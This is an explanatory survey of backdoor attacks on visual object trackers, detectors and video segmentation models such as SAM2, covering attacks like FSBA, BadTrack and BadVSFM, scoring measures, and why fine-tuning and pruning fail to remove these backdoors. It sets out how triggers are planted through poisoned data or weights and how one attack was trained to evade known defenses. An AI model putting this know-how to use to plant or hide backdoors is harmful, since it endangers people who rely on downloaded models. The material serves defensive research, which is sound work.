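# Why image-classifier backdoor defenses transfer poorly to trackers and video pipelines

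## Backdoors, trackers and the measures used to judge a defense

A backdoor is behavior that someone hides in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Suppose a classifier with a backdoor assigns one label to each photograph of a road sign. It can label every ordinary photograph correctly and pass its buyer's accuracy tests, yet still return "speed limit" for any stop sign that carries the trigger, a small yellow sticker. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, most backdoor attacks are designed for image classifiers and tied to one label chosen by the adversary. The trigger works on any image without further computation, whereas an adversarial attack doesn't alter training and must compute a new perturbation for each input.

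Backdoors usually enter through third-party data and models. Training a good vision model takes a lot of data and computing time, so developers download datasets, pretrained backbone networks and sometimes whole models, and they rarely know how these were made.

Four kinds of backdoor defense for classifiers matter here. Fine-tuning trains the suspect model a little further on clean examples to try to overwrite the hidden behavior. Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor depends on them. Trigger inversion uses optimization to search for a small pattern that changes the model's output across many inputs, which is a sign of a backdoor. Input perturbation alters the input, either to disrupt the trigger or to test whether the output stays suspiciously stable.

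### How video models turn frames into boxes and masks

The user marks one object with a box in the first frame of a video, and the tracker returns that object's box in every later frame. The first box is the only description of the object that the tracker gets. The object may be a car, a sheep or a guitar, and the tracker has no list of categories to choose from.

Most backdoor experiments on trackers use Siamese trackers, which pass two images through the same backbone network. One is the template, a crop of the first frame around the object. The other is the search region, a larger crop of the current frame centered on the last predicted box, so an error in one frame shifts the crop for the next. *BadTrack* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) gives the crop sizes for SiamRPN++, a widely used Siamese tracker. For an object of width w and height h, the template is a square with side √[(w + (w+h)/2)(h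 + (w+h)/2)], and the search region is a square with sides twice as long. An object 100 pixels wide and 60 high therefore gets a template of about 159 by 159 pixels and a search region of about 317 by 317, which the software rescales to 127 by 127 and 255 by 255. Both crops include a fair amount of background.

The backbone turns each crop into a set of features, and the network compares the two sets. A classification branch then produces a score map, a grid whose cells show how likely the object is to be at each candidate position. A regression branch predicts the location and size of the box. *Towards Reliable Visual Object Tracking* (Cheng, 2023) describes a further step that matters for backdoors. Many trackers apply a cosine window penalty, which lowers the scores near the edge of the map so that distractions around the object count for less. The tracker then picks the cell with the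 highest adjusted score and uses the box predicted there. In most such trackers the template stays the same for the whole video, so a trigger on the object in the first frame is part of every later comparison.

A one-stream transformer tracker processes the template and the search region in a single pass instead of separate ones. OSTrack, the best-known example in this literature, cuts both into small patches and feeds all the patches through the transformer layers together, so it extracts and compares features in one operation. It still outputs a score map, a classification and a box. OSTrack also has optional modules that discard background patches along the way. The attack of Li and colleagues relies on the features that a Siamese backbone extracts from each crop, and Huang and colleagues argue that it therefore does not carry over to one-stream trackers.

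Nobody can draw a starting box around every car that passes a traffic camera, so engineers mostly use tracking by detection. An object detector processes each frame separately and returns boxes, each with a class ("car", "person") and a confidence score. A second component then links boxes across frames into tracks by predicting where each object will be next and matching the prediction against the new boxes, sometimes using appearance as well. The obvious place for a backdoor in such a system is the detector. *DETOUR* (2026) presents a backdoor for detection transformers that uses semantic triggers instead of pasted patches, works across varied fields of view and trigger positions, and preserves accuracy on trigger-free images. Some newer systems separate the two components less clearly, passing an internal state for each object from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacks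 these propagation-based trackers through that state, but uses adversarial disturbances rather than a backdoor.

Segmentation models return masks, which mark an object pixel by pixel. SAM2 is the most influential promptable segmentation model for video. The user points at an object with a click, a box or a rough mask. An image encoder turns the frame into features, a prompt encoder does the same for the user's input, and a mask decoder combines the two into a mask. SAM2 also stores features of the object from frames it has already processed in a memory bank, which it uses to segment later frames. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of SAM2 that several groups have adapted for special uses, including BioSAM2 and MedSAM2 for medical video and EdgeTAM, a lighter model for phones. A hospital that downloads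 an adapted model gets the weights but has to trust that the model was trained properly.

### The attacks that serve as test cases

How much an adversary can do depends mostly on who trains the model. In a training-controlled attack, the adversary trains and supplies the model, and can change the data, the training objective or the network. In a poison-only attack, the victim trains the model normally and the adversary can alter only part of the data. A poison-only attack requires less of the adversary and is harder to rule out, because almost everyone who trains a tracker uses public datasets.

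FSBA, the few-shot attack of Li and colleagues, is training-controlled and untargeted. The victim downloads a tracker that performs normally until a small black-and-white square appears on the object. The tracker then loses the object, even if the square was there only in the first frame. In the main tests, the square covers 1 percent of the search area. Li and colleagues also printed the pattern and stuck it on an iPad and on a person. The predicted boxes were far too small, and in the iPad video the tracker ended on the wrong object. These two videos show that the trigger can still work after being printed and filmed with a phone, but they are only a demonstration.

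BadTrack is a poison-only, untargeted attack. By default, the adversary alters 10 percent of the training data. The stealthier of its two versions leaves every annotation correct, so checking the boxes by hand reveals no errors. While the trigger is on the object, the tracker drifts away, often to a similar object nearby or to the half of the object without the trigger. Huang and colleagues report that once the trigger disappears, the tracker will probably find the object again if the search region still contains it.

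TAT, from Cheng's doctoral work, is a training-controlled, targeted attack that makes the tracker's box jump from the object to the trigger and follow the trigger from then on. The trigger must appear in both the template and the search region. If it appears only in the template, the tracker keeps following the real object with a modest loss of accuracy. Cheng also trained a version to evade two known defenses, one based on pruning and one on input perturbation.

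Gu, Shao and colleagues (2025) took the next step in *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking*, steering two Siamese trackers without controlling their training. The adversary needs access to only part of the training data and can make the tracker's box too large or too small, move it along a chosen path, or do both. This is harder to spot than a lost object because the tracker still outputs a moving box.

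TSBA is also a poison-only attack, which Zhang, Pu and colleagues (2026) classify as targeted. Its main visible effect is a sharp drop in tracking performance when the trigger appears. TSBA is of interest mainly for the range of trackers tested, which includes ones that use temporal information as well as Siamese and transformer ones. BadTrack had little effect on DiMP, which keeps learning while it runs and was the only tracker of a different design tested.

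BadVSFM extends the problem to SAM2 and related models. The adversary fine-tunes a public model and publishes the weights but keeps the training videos private, as many honest providers do. When the trigger appears, the model returns an empty mask for the object the user selected, whatever type of prompt they used. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier attack applied directly succeeded in only about 5 percent of cases, because the model's attention stayed on the prompted object. Classifier attacks, like classifier defenses, therefore transfer poorly to video models, and attackers have had to adapt them.

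### What a defender may have to work with

A company that downloads a finished model has the weights and can usually collect some clean video of its own, but it does not have the training data. FSBA, TAT and BadVSFM all put the defender in this position. A victim of BadTrack, TSBA or the attack of Gu and colleagues has more to work with in theory, because it trained the model and has the weights, the code and the entire training set, but it doesn't know which frames are poisoned. A customer of a commercial tracking service has only the outputs, which are the boxes and perhaps a confidence score for each.

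The defenses available depend largely on what the defender can access. Fine-tuning and pruning need the model's weights and some clean data. Trigger inversion normally needs the weights too, because it follows the model's gradients to search for a pattern, though some versions use only the model's outputs. Input perturbation can work with outputs alone if the defender can alter the video before it reaches the model. Searching for poisoned frames requires the training data, which the adversary keeps in a training-controlled attack.

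### How to score a tracker, and a defense

For trackers, precision is the share of frames in which the center of the predicted box lies close to the true center, usually within 20 pixels. It ignores the size of the box, so a tracker whose box has shrunk to a dot in the middle of the object still gets a perfect score. The other common measure, AUC, is based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover together. IoU is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for a complete miss. AUC is the area under the curve that shows the share of frames whose IoU exceeds a threshold, as the threshold runs from 0 to 1. It is close to the average IoU over all frames.

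Expected average overlap (EAO) comes from the VOT challenge, an annual competition for trackers. It estimates a tracker's average overlap on a video of typical length, and it falls both when the boxes are imprecise and when the tracker keeps losing the object. The 2018 edition restarts a tracker whenever it loses the object, and the benchmark's "accuracy" counts only the frames in which the tracker still has it. When Huang and colleagues tested the stealthier version of BadTrack on SiamRPN++, the trigger cut the backdoored model's EAO from 0.368 to 0.075, but its accuracy fell only from 0.602 to 0.520. A defense paper that reported accuracy alone could therefore make a tracker that keeps losing the object look nearly unaffected.

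Detectors are judged by a different measure, mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its box overlaps a real object enough. Precision here is the share of reported boxes that are correct, which differs from its meaning for trackers. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Accepting less confident detections raises recall and tends to lower precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean over classes.

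Classifier attacks have a simpler measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that get the adversary's label. The outcome for each image is binary. An untargeted tracker backdoor has no equivalent measure, because the tracker outputs four continuous numbers per frame, the adversary does not specify a particular wrong output, and failure comes in degrees: the box may be slightly off, cover half the object, or drift away and return. Counting an attack as successful whenever the overlap drops below a threshold such as 0.5 would include failures the backdoor didn't cause, since benign trackers also drop below 0.5 on hard videos, and a trigger pasted over part of an object makes any video somewhat harder to track.

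Targeted attacks allow better substitutes for attack success rate. Cheng measures precision against the position of the trigger instead of the object. By this measure, a backdoored SiamRPN++ followed the trigger in 97.8 percent of frames on the OTB100 benchmark, compared with 15.4 percent for a benign one. Gu and colleagues use a size ratio for the boxes and a slope for the path. At the strongest enlargement setting, the ratio on the GOT10K videos rose from 1.07 for a benign SiamFC++, another Siamese tracker, to as much as 1.78 for a backdoored one. BadVSFM comes closest to the classifier case because its target is a single definite output, the empty mask. It can therefore report a true attack success rate, which was 95.3 percent in one main setting with click prompts. These numbers are not comparable with one another, and none of them covers FSBA or BadTrack.

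What all the tracker attacks do permit is a comparison of scores with and without the trigger. Clean performance is the model's score on videos without it and triggered performance the score on videos with it. A defense should raise the second without hurting the first. To put defenses on one scale, this reference uses a measure of its own, the recovery share:

recovery share = (triggered score after defense − triggered score before defense) ÷ (benign model's triggered score − triggered score before defense)

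The benign model here is the same tracker trained without a backdoor. The right ceiling is its score on triggered videos, not clean ones, because no defense can restore the part of the object that the patch covers. FSBA's trigger, shown in the first frame only, lowers the precision of a benign SiamFC++ on OTB100 only from 84.38 to 80.89 percent, but the backdoored version falls to 25.52 percent. If a defense raised that to 50 percent, the recovery share would be (50 − 25.52) ÷ (80.89 − 25.52), or 44 percent. A share of zero means the defense did nothing for triggered videos, and a negative share means it made the results on them worse.

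The table gives the inputs for four pairs of attack and tracker. The FSBA scores come from Li and colleagues, with the trigger in the first frame only. The BadTrack scores come from Huang and colleagues and are for the stealthier version of the attack, with the trigger in every frame after the first. The last column is the denominator of the recovery share.

| Attack and tracker | Videos and measure | Benign, clean | Benign, triggered | Backdoored, clean | Backdoored, triggered | Gap to recover |
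|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSBA, SiamFC++ | OTB100, precision (%) | 84.38 | 80.89 | 84.01 | 25.52 | 55.37 |
| FSBA, SiamRPN++ | OTB100, precision (%) | 84.37 | 82.78 | 78.85 | 19.78 | 63.00 |
| BadTrack, SiamRPN++ | VOT2018, EAO | 0.359 | 0.334 | 0.368 | 0.075 | 0.259 |
| BadTrack, OSTrack | LaSOT, AUC (%) | 68.11 | 67.48 | 68.85 | 17.49 | 49.99 |

The clean columns also suggest what a careful buyer could notice. Both BadTrack trackers do slightly better on clean video than their benign counterparts, so the buyer would see no drop. FSBA lowers SiamRPN++'s clean precision by more than five points, which a buyer who had the published figures might well find odd.

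Calculating the recovery share requires a benign twin of the backdoored model, which researchers can train but a real defender almost never has. It can therefore measure how well a defense works in an experiment, but not whether a deployed tracker is now safe. The share is also uninformative when the attack had little effect. BadTrack's other version, which alters annotations, barely affects OSTrack: the backdoored tracker scores 67.78 on triggered LaSOT videos and the benign one 67.48, so there is no loss to recover and the denominator is negative. The recovery share doesn't measure damage to clean performance either. A defense could restore half of the lost triggered score in a way that makes the tracker worse on every ordinary video, and the share would still be 50 percent, so the clean score has to be reported with it.

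## What classifier defenses assume and what trackers lack

Backdoor defenses for image classifiers rely on four mostly unstated assumptions: there is a fixed list of labels that includes the adversary's target, each input gives one output, inputs are independent of one another, and a backdoor shows up as a changed label.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the best-known classifier defenses, from trigger inversion to pruning, and concludes that they share an implicit single-label assumption that does not transfer to object detectors. This is probably too strong for pruning, which Li and colleagues could try on a tracker because it requires neither classes nor a target. The four assumptions matter most for methods that have to find a backdoor or recognize a triggered input. If pruning and fine-tuning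 fail on trackers, the lack of a label list can't be the only reason.

### No list of labels and no single output

Trigger inversion searches, for each of a classifier's labels, for a small pattern that would make the classifier assign that label to images of other classes. Trackers are category-agnostic, so the adversary has no target class to specify during training, as Huang and colleagues point out. A tracker is expected to follow any of the 563 classes of moving objects in GOT10K, a common benchmark.

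The classification branch has two labels, but they describe whether a candidate box matches the template rather than what kind of object it contains. In training, a box is labeled +1 if it lies in the central area of the object and −1 otherwise. The same dog is +1 when the template shows that dog and −1 when the template shows the ball beside it. BadTrack has something like a target label, because the tracker learns to treat whatever carries the trigger as background. A defender could search for a pattern that turns +1 into −1, but would probably find many that are unrelated to the backdoor, since covering enough of any object makes it stop matching its template.

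The output is also harder to inspect. Besides its classification and regression branches, SiamFC++ has a centerness branch that estimates how close each position is to the middle of the object. The tracker takes the best position in the search region, so the effect of a trigger depends on what else is in view. In Huang and colleagues' examples from a backdoored OSTrack, the tracker usually keeps following the triggered object against a plain background, because the object still resembles the template more than empty background does. But it loses a white fox on a white background, and it follows a crab correctly only until another object appears. Input-perturbation detection depends on a suspiciously stable output, and a trigger whose effect varies this much with the scene may not produce one.

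A tracker also takes two inputs instead of one, a template and a search region, and the trigger can be in either or both. Li and colleagues mapped which parts of the search region most influenced a SiamFC++ tracker with the FSBA backdoor. The tracker's attention moved away from the object when the trigger was in only one input, and tended to settle on the trigger when it was in both. A defender who tests the search region with a clean template could therefore see different behavior than when the first frame contains the trigger.

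A tracker can also fail without a change of label. In Li and colleagues' successful FSBA attacks, the box moves to another object or becomes far too large or far too small. Gu and colleagues went further and controlled the path of the box. In their strongest setting on GOT10K, the slope of the path rose from 0.059 for a benign SiamFC++ to 0.291 for a backdoored one. When they wanted the box to stay put, the slope fell from 0.036 to as little as 0.004. A box that stops moving while the object moves away is a serious failure for a surveillance system.

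Video segmentation models can be wrong in even more ways. Zhang and colleagues, who developed BadVSFM, trained one version to return a circle in the middle of the frame instead of an empty mask. With click prompts, the predicted mask overlapped the circle by 42 percent on average. The circle was therefore harder to impose than the empty mask, but no list of labels would capture the resulting error.

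### How one wrong box chooses the next frame

A classifier defense can judge each image separately because one image's label doesn't affect the next. In a Siamese tracker, an error in one box shifts the next search region and can change its size.

Take an object 60 pixels wide and 40 high, tracked by SiamRPN++. The average of width and height is 50, so the template has a side of √[(60 + 50)(40 + 50)] = √9,900, or about 99.5 pixels. The search region has a side of about 199 pixels, which means that it reaches 99.5 pixels from its center in each direction. The object itself reaches 30 pixels to the left and right of its own center. Suppose the last predicted box is off horizontally by some distance:

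- Up to about 70 pixels, the whole object is still inside the search region.
- At 99.5 pixels, half of it is outside.
- Beyond about 130 pixels, slightly more than twice the object's width, none of it is inside.

For a purely vertical error, the last figure is about 120 pixels, because the object is wider than it is tall. OSTrack computes the side of its template as 2√(wh), which is 98 pixels here, so the distances are nearly the same.

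A single bad frame normally can't push the object completely out of the search region. If the region starts centered on the object and the predicted center is inside it, the horizontal error is at most 99.5 pixels, and the cosine window makes an error that large even less likely. But errors in the same direction add up. If the box moves 20 pixels further from the object in every frame, the object is outside the search region after seven frames, or less than a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second. The first of those seven errors would still count as a hit under the usual 20-pixel precision threshold. At 5 pixels per frame, it takes 26 frames, still less than a second. A defense could therefore remove most of the error in each frame and the tracker could still lose the object, unless something moves the box back toward it.

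Errors in the predicted size make this worse. If the predicted box has shrunk to 30 by 20 pixels and the tracker uses that size directly, the next search region is only 99.5 pixels wide. The real object, still 60 pixels wide, then leaves the region when the position error reaches about 80 pixels instead of 130.

Once the object is outside the search region, the tracker still picks the highest score on the map. It returns a box in the background or on another object, and centers the next search region there. The trigger may have disappeared by then, but the tracker is searching the wrong place and can stay lost. Huang and colleagues observed that trackers attacked with BadTrack usually recover when the search region still contains the object, which fits this account. Some FSBA videos also fit it. In these, the tracker follows the wrong object for a while and then returns to the right one.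 Li and colleagues think the object's own movement probably brought it back under the predicted box. The 130-pixel limit comes from the crop formula, though, and real trackers could lose an object well before reaching it.

Li and colleagues describe tracking as a first-order Markov process, meaning that each step depends only on the one before. This isn't quite right for trackers that keep the first template, because a trigger in the first frame spoils every later comparison even if the box never drifts. More importantly, they observe that training works differently from tracking. Training software splits videos into separate frames and pairs them up, so the model is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. FSBA likewise optimizes only to disturb the features of single frames, and the tracker's feedback loop carries the error forward.

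### Classifier attacks transfer poorly too

The same differences also hinder attackers. Before designing FSBA, Li and colleagues tried the obvious approach, which they call BOBA (branch-oriented backdoor attack). It treats the tracker's classification branch as an ordinary classifier and flips the object and background labels on triggered training examples. The table shows the resulting precision on OTB100 when only the first frame contains the trigger.

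| Tracker | Branches besides classification | Benign (%) | BOBA (%) | FSBA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | none | 72.43 | 11.44 | 11.06 |
| SiamRPN++ | box regression | 82.78 | 35.71 | 19.78 |
| SiamFC++ | box regression, centerness | 80.89 | 77.51 | 25.52 |

Label flipping barely works on SiamFC++. The attacked tracker still scores 77.51 percent, 3.4 points below the benign tracker, and putting the trigger in the first tenth of the frames lowers the score only to 75.67. On SiamFC, which has only a classification branch, the label-flipping attack BOBA does almost as much damage as FSBA.

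Li and colleagues conclude that BOBA is ineffective against both of the newer trackers, but their results show a clear failure only on SiamFC++. SiamRPN++ fell from 82.78 to 35.71 percent under the attack, which is a large drop. On LaSOT, a benchmark of longer videos, BOBA cut the tracker's AUC with a one-frame trigger to 10.86 percent, compared with 47.67 for a benign model. BOBA's main weakness on SiamRPN++ is that it is easy to notice, because it also lowered the AUC on clean LaSOT videos from 48.79 to 34.15.

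Their explanation has two parts. The first is feature separation, the distance between the backbone's features for a crop with the trigger and for the same crop without it. This distance grew as SiamFC learned the flipped labels. In the other two trackers it stayed flat or shrank, although the training error on the flipped labels kept falling.

The second part is the number of branches. BOBA acts only on the classification branch, and Li and colleagues argue that each additional branch makes it harder for BOBA to separate the features. As evidence, they compare the training loss on triggered and clean frames in each branch. In SiamFC++, BOBA produced a difference of 0.43 in the classification branch but only 0.03 in box regression, less than the 0.05 of a benign model. FSBA raised the regression difference to 0.54.

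So BOBA left the regression branch of SiamFC++ largely untouched. It is less certain that the extra branches caused the failure, because the comparison includes only three trackers, which also differ in their backbones and training data. The SiamFC++ training recipe also freezes the backbone's convolutional layers for the first 10 of 20 epochs and then unfreezes only two stages of them. That alone could have made it harder for flipped labels to change the features. FSBA succeeded with the same recipe, but it targets the features directly.

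The classifier attack failed more completely on video segmentation models. Zhang and colleagues applied BadNet, the standard classifier backdoor, to SAM2. They put a patch on 5 percent of the training frames, paired those frames with empty masks, and tested with the patch in every frame. With click prompts on the DAVIS benchmark, the model returned an empty mask in 3.5 percent of frames, compared with 2.1 percent for a clean model. The success rate was zero with box and mask prompts, and zero for all prompts on the LVOS benchmark. Three other attacks from image models reached at most 4 percent. BadVSFM used the same patch and reached 93 percent with click prompts on DAVIS.

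To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients of clean and triggered frames in SAM2's image encoder. A gradient is the direction in which a training example would change the model's weights. For each pair of frames, they measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Under BadNet, the mean and median were between 0.26 and 0.29, and fewer than 5 percent of pairs had a negative value. Under BadVSFM, both were −0.214, and 95 percent of pairs were negative. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that BadNet training fits clean and triggered frames in much the same way, so the encoder never learns a separate representation of the trigger. Their attention maps are consistent with this interpretation. BadNet's look almost identical with and without the patch, while BadVSFM's have a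 sharp peak on it.

This is plausible, but a cosine of 0.27 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees, which is weak agreement. BadVSFM also trains the encoder to treat clean and triggered frames differently, so one would expect their gradients to conflict. The comparison shows that the two attacks train the encoder differently, but it doesn't prove that aligned gradients made BadNet fail.

### Features or labels?

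Both groups' explanations suggest that a backdoor in a tracker or video segmentation model works when the trigger changes the features, and that changing the labels is not enough. If so, inspecting or repairing only the classification branch of a Siamese tracker would probably leave such a backdoor in place, because all the tracker's branches use the same backbone features.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence in a different experiment, where they applied the two stages of BadVSFM separately. With click prompts, changing only the encoder gave a success rate of 94.4 percent, and changing only the decoder gave 3.9 percent. Both stages together gave 93.0 percent, so the decoder stage added nothing to the backdoor with click prompts. It repaired much of the damage to clean performance, however, raising the average overlap with the true masks from 0.389 to 0.556. With mask prompts,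 where the user supplies the object's outline, adding the decoder stage raised the success rate slightly, from 39.5 to 48.3 percent. For this attack on SAM2, the backdoor therefore depends mostly on the encoder's features.

The evidence for FSBA is a correlation. Li and colleagues trained SiamFC with different amounts of poisoned data and measured the feature separation each time. As poisoning increased from 2 to 4 to 10 percent, separation rose from 0.51 to 1.04 to 8.46, and precision with a one-frame trigger fell from 63.83 to 31.31 to 11.06 percent, as the feature explanation predicts. But FSBA maximizes this separation by design, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of separation from other effects of adding more poisoned data.

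Poison-only attacks are harder to reconcile with this account. BadTrack has no special feature objective, and ordinary training is enough to link its trigger with the background class. Its version with altered annotations cut SiamRPN++'s AUC on triggered LaSOT videos to 7.24 percent, compared with 44.83 percent for a benign tracker. Gu and colleagues' attack also works through poisoned data alone, and it changes the box's size and path, which label flipping in BOBA could not do. These results refute any claim that corrupted training data can't create a strong tracker backdoor.

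A weaker claim is still tenable, namely that corrupted data may introduce a backdoor that ends up in the features. BOBA on SiamFC is an example, since flipping labels alone separated the features. BadTrack may do the same. Zhang and colleagues' TSBA is also suggestive, because it optimizes its triggers with a contrastive loss, which usually works on distances between representations. For all the poison-only attacks, however, the backdoor's location is still a conjecture. One test would be to freeze the backbone of a poisoned tracker, retrain everything else from scratch on clean data, and see whether the trigger still works.

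The type of tracker also matters. BadTrack with altered annotations hardly affects OSTrack. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a transformer tracker learns from patches of the entire search region and so tolerates wrong annotations better. They also ruled out the possibility that OSTrack's optional modules for discarding background patches protected it. Without these modules, AUC on triggered LaSOT videos was 67.88 percent for the version of BadTrack with altered annotations and 20.28 percent for the one with correct annotations, close to the results with the modules.

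### Object detectors have classes but return many boxes

Object detectors fall between classifiers and trackers because two of the four assumptions hold for them at least partly. They have a fixed list of classes, and a wrong box in one frame doesn't change the detector's input in the next, though the component that links boxes into tracks may carry the error forward.

Classifier defenses assume that a model gives a single output, but object detectors give many. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* that Faster R-CNN, a common detector, generates around 17,100 candidate boxes for an image, and a trigger can affect many of the candidates near it. The trigger can make an object vanish or create a "ghost" detection where there is no object. A defense that checks the stability of each detection has particular trouble with vanished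 objects, because it has no detection to check.

*AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) counts K² − K + 4 possible targets for an adversary attacking a detector with K classes. The adversary can remove, mislabel or invent objects across all classes at once, and can also limit removal and mislabeling to particular classes. This gives 384 targets for the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC dataset and 6,324 for the 80 classes of MS-COCO, whereas a classifier with the same classes would have 20 or 80 target labels.

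BadNet works on detectors when it has only one target, such as making people disappear, but Lu and colleagues found that its success rate drops sharply as the adversary adds more targets. On SAM2, BadNet failed even with a single target. This suggests that classes help the attacker as well as the defender, although the models differ in many other ways.

Making objects disappear seems slightly harder than mislabeling them. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes simultaneous attacks on a person and an umbrella in videos processed by the YOLOv3 detector. Success was lowest when both objects had to disappear, which the paper attributes to the need to suppress several boxes. Even then, the average success rate was 95.41 percent, so the added difficulty gives defenders little protection.

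A backdoor attack on a model that predicts classes may still have no target class for a defense to find. Wang and colleagues discuss Detector Collapse, an attack in which one trigger disrupts detections across the whole scene without turning any particular class into another. ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion method for detectors, narrows its search by looking for such class changes, so it fails against this attack. Another defense, MIA, checks for disagreement between the region-proposal and classification stages of a two-stage detector. Detector Collapse removes that disagreement by corrupting classification and box regression together.

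Wang and colleagues use the classes differently, by counting them across a detector's candidate boxes before the final step, non-maximum suppression, discards overlapping duplicates. Over a set of clean images, a benign detector's counts roughly match how often each class appeared in its training data, while a backdoored detector's counts tend to deviate, even with no trigger present. A defender can compare the counts with the training frequencies without guessing the target or the trigger. A category-agnostic tracker doesn't produce such counts because its candidates are only object or background, and the proportions depend on the crop and the template.

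## Repairing the model by fine-tuning and pruning

Fine-tuning and pruning don't require a list of classes, so they can be applied to trackers. Researchers tested both methods against five of their own attacks on trackers, object detectors and video segmentation models, and neither method removed any of the backdoors. The repairs undid much more of the damage in some cases than in others, but the experiments don't show whether the models or the attacks account for the difference.

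### Why the repairs work on classifiers

Pruning assumes that a backdoor uses a network's spare capacity. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) examined backdoored networks for recognizing faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. In the last convolutional layer of the face network, some neurons were nearly inactive on ordinary photographs but responded when the person wore the trigger, a particular pair of sunglasses. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't observe that response, but can find the neurons that are inactive on clean images.

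The defender runs clean validation images through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. (In a convolutional layer, removing a neuron means removing a channel, one of the layer's feature maps.) The defender checks accuracy on clean images after each removal and stops when it has fallen too far. Liu and colleagues describe three phases. The first removals change nothing, because neither clean nor triggered images activate those neurons. The next removals weaken the backdoor, because only the trigger activates those neurons. Later removals reduce clean accuracy, because the network needs those neurons for its ordinary task.

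With the loss of clean accuracy limited to about 4 percent, the attack success rate fell from 99 to 0 percent for faces, from 77 to 13 percent for digits, and from 98 to 35 percent for traffic signs. The rate dropped sharply only after Liu and colleagues had pruned 68 to 82 percent of the neurons in the layer.

Fine-tuning relies on the network forgetting the trigger as it trains on new examples. But clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the training objective doesn't penalize the response to it, which fades only as a side effect of other changes. The problem is worse with ReLU neurons, whose output and gradient are both zero when their input is negative. A backdoor neuron that is inactive on every clean example therefore receives no correction.

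Pruning removes neurons that stay silent on clean inputs, but an adversary can avoid leaving any. Liu and colleagues built a "pruning-aware" attack that concentrates clean and backdoor behavior in the same neurons, so a defender can't remove one behavior without the other. Fine-tuning has a better chance against this attack because clean examples activate the shared neurons and change their weights. Fine-pruning combines the two methods by removing the silent neurons and then retraining the rest of the network. In some cases it cut the attack success rate to zero while reducing clean accuracy by 0.4 percent. Liu and colleagues concluded that neither pruning nor fine-tuning alone is enough against a sophisticated adversary. Their work was almost entirely about classifiers.

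### Fine-tuning a backdoored tracker

Li and colleagues took a SiamFC++ tracker that contained the FSBA backdoor and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 5 or 10 percent samples of clean data, drawn either from the tracker's own training datasets or from GOT10K, which it had not seen in training. In every case, precision on clean OTB100 videos still exceeded precision on triggered ones by more than 40 points. The difference was 58.5 points before fine-tuning, and it is 3.5 points for a benign tracker.

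Such a gap limits how much of the lost precision fine-tuning could have restored, but doesn't give the exact share. If clean precision stayed near 84 percent, then triggered precision ended below 44 percent, and fine-tuning restored at most about a third of the precision lost to the trigger. Color jitter restored less than that on the same tracker.

The fine-tuning was fairly gentle. Twenty epochs on 5 percent of a dataset amount to one pass through all of it, compared with 20 passes in the original training. Li and colleagues also reused the settings from the last 10 epochs of that training, when the learning rate has already fallen to about half its peak and the early convolutional layers stay frozen. Freezing those layers probably didn't preserve the backdoor, since the attack seems to have followed the same freezing rules and would have left them unchanged too. The low learning rate is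 more likely to have preserved it, because small updates help retain everything the network has learned, including the backdoor as well as clean performance. A defender might have done better with a higher rate.

Fine-tuning did more against BadTrack. Huang and colleagues took a SiamRPN++ tracker backdoored with the stealthier version of the attack and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 5 percent of the clean training data. Its EAO on triggered VOT2018 videos rose from 0.075 to about 0.2, which recovers about 48 percent of the gap to the benign tracker's 0.334. They call BadTrack robust to fine-tuning because 0.2 is still far below the score on clean videos. The tracker remains unfit to deploy, but the defense partly transferred, since a short fine-tuning run on little data undid nearly half of the damage.

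They also fine-tuned on all of the clean training data for 20 epochs, as long as the original training. Performance on triggered inputs still did not recover completely, and clean performance fell, which they attributed to overfitting. They note that this takes as much training as building a benign tracker from scratch, which a defender with that much trustworthy data should do instead. A tracker trained on clean data from fresh weights never acquires the backdoor, but one that starts from backdoored weights keeps part of it after a similar amount of training, as one would expect if clean examples do little to make the network unlearn the trigger.

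Several differences could explain the gap between the two results. FSBA manipulates features directly, while BadTrack only poisons data. The trackers and measures also differ, as does the position of the trigger, which contaminates the template in FSBA but not in BadTrack. VOT2018 also restarts the tracker after a failure, so one failure doesn't ruin the rest of the video.

### Pruning channels and attention heads

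To prune the same SiamFC++ tracker, Li and colleagues ran 5 percent of the clean training examples through it and removed the channels with the smallest activations from the last layers of its backbone. The table shows precision on OTB100 when only the first frame contains the trigger. The recovery share is relative to the benign tracker's precision of 80.89 percent.

| Channels removed | Clean precision (%) | Triggered precision (%) | Recovery share |
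|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.01 | 25.52 | |
| 5% | 51.04 | 26.70 | 2% |
| 10% | 50.97 | 27.40 | 3% |
| 15% | 50.19 | 27.42 | 3% |
| 20% | 50.40 | 29.04 | 6% |
| 25% | 46.23 | 25.29 | 0% |
| 30% | 43.31 | 21.69 | −7% |

At best, pruning raised triggered precision by 3.5 points while lowering clean precision by 33.6 points. The gap between the two scores shrank from 58.5 to 21.4 points because the tracker had become bad at following anything, with or without the trigger. Comparing only the gaps would make pruning look better than fine-tuning.

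Nearly all of the drop in the clean column comes from pruning the first 5 percent of channels, even though these should be the most expendable. Pruning another 15 percent lowers the score by less than a point. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' networks lost little clean accuracy until more than two thirds of a layer had been pruned. These layers of a tracker may have little spare capacity. Siamese trackers commonly compare the template with the search region channel by channel, so even a channel with low activation might help to tell two similar objects apart.

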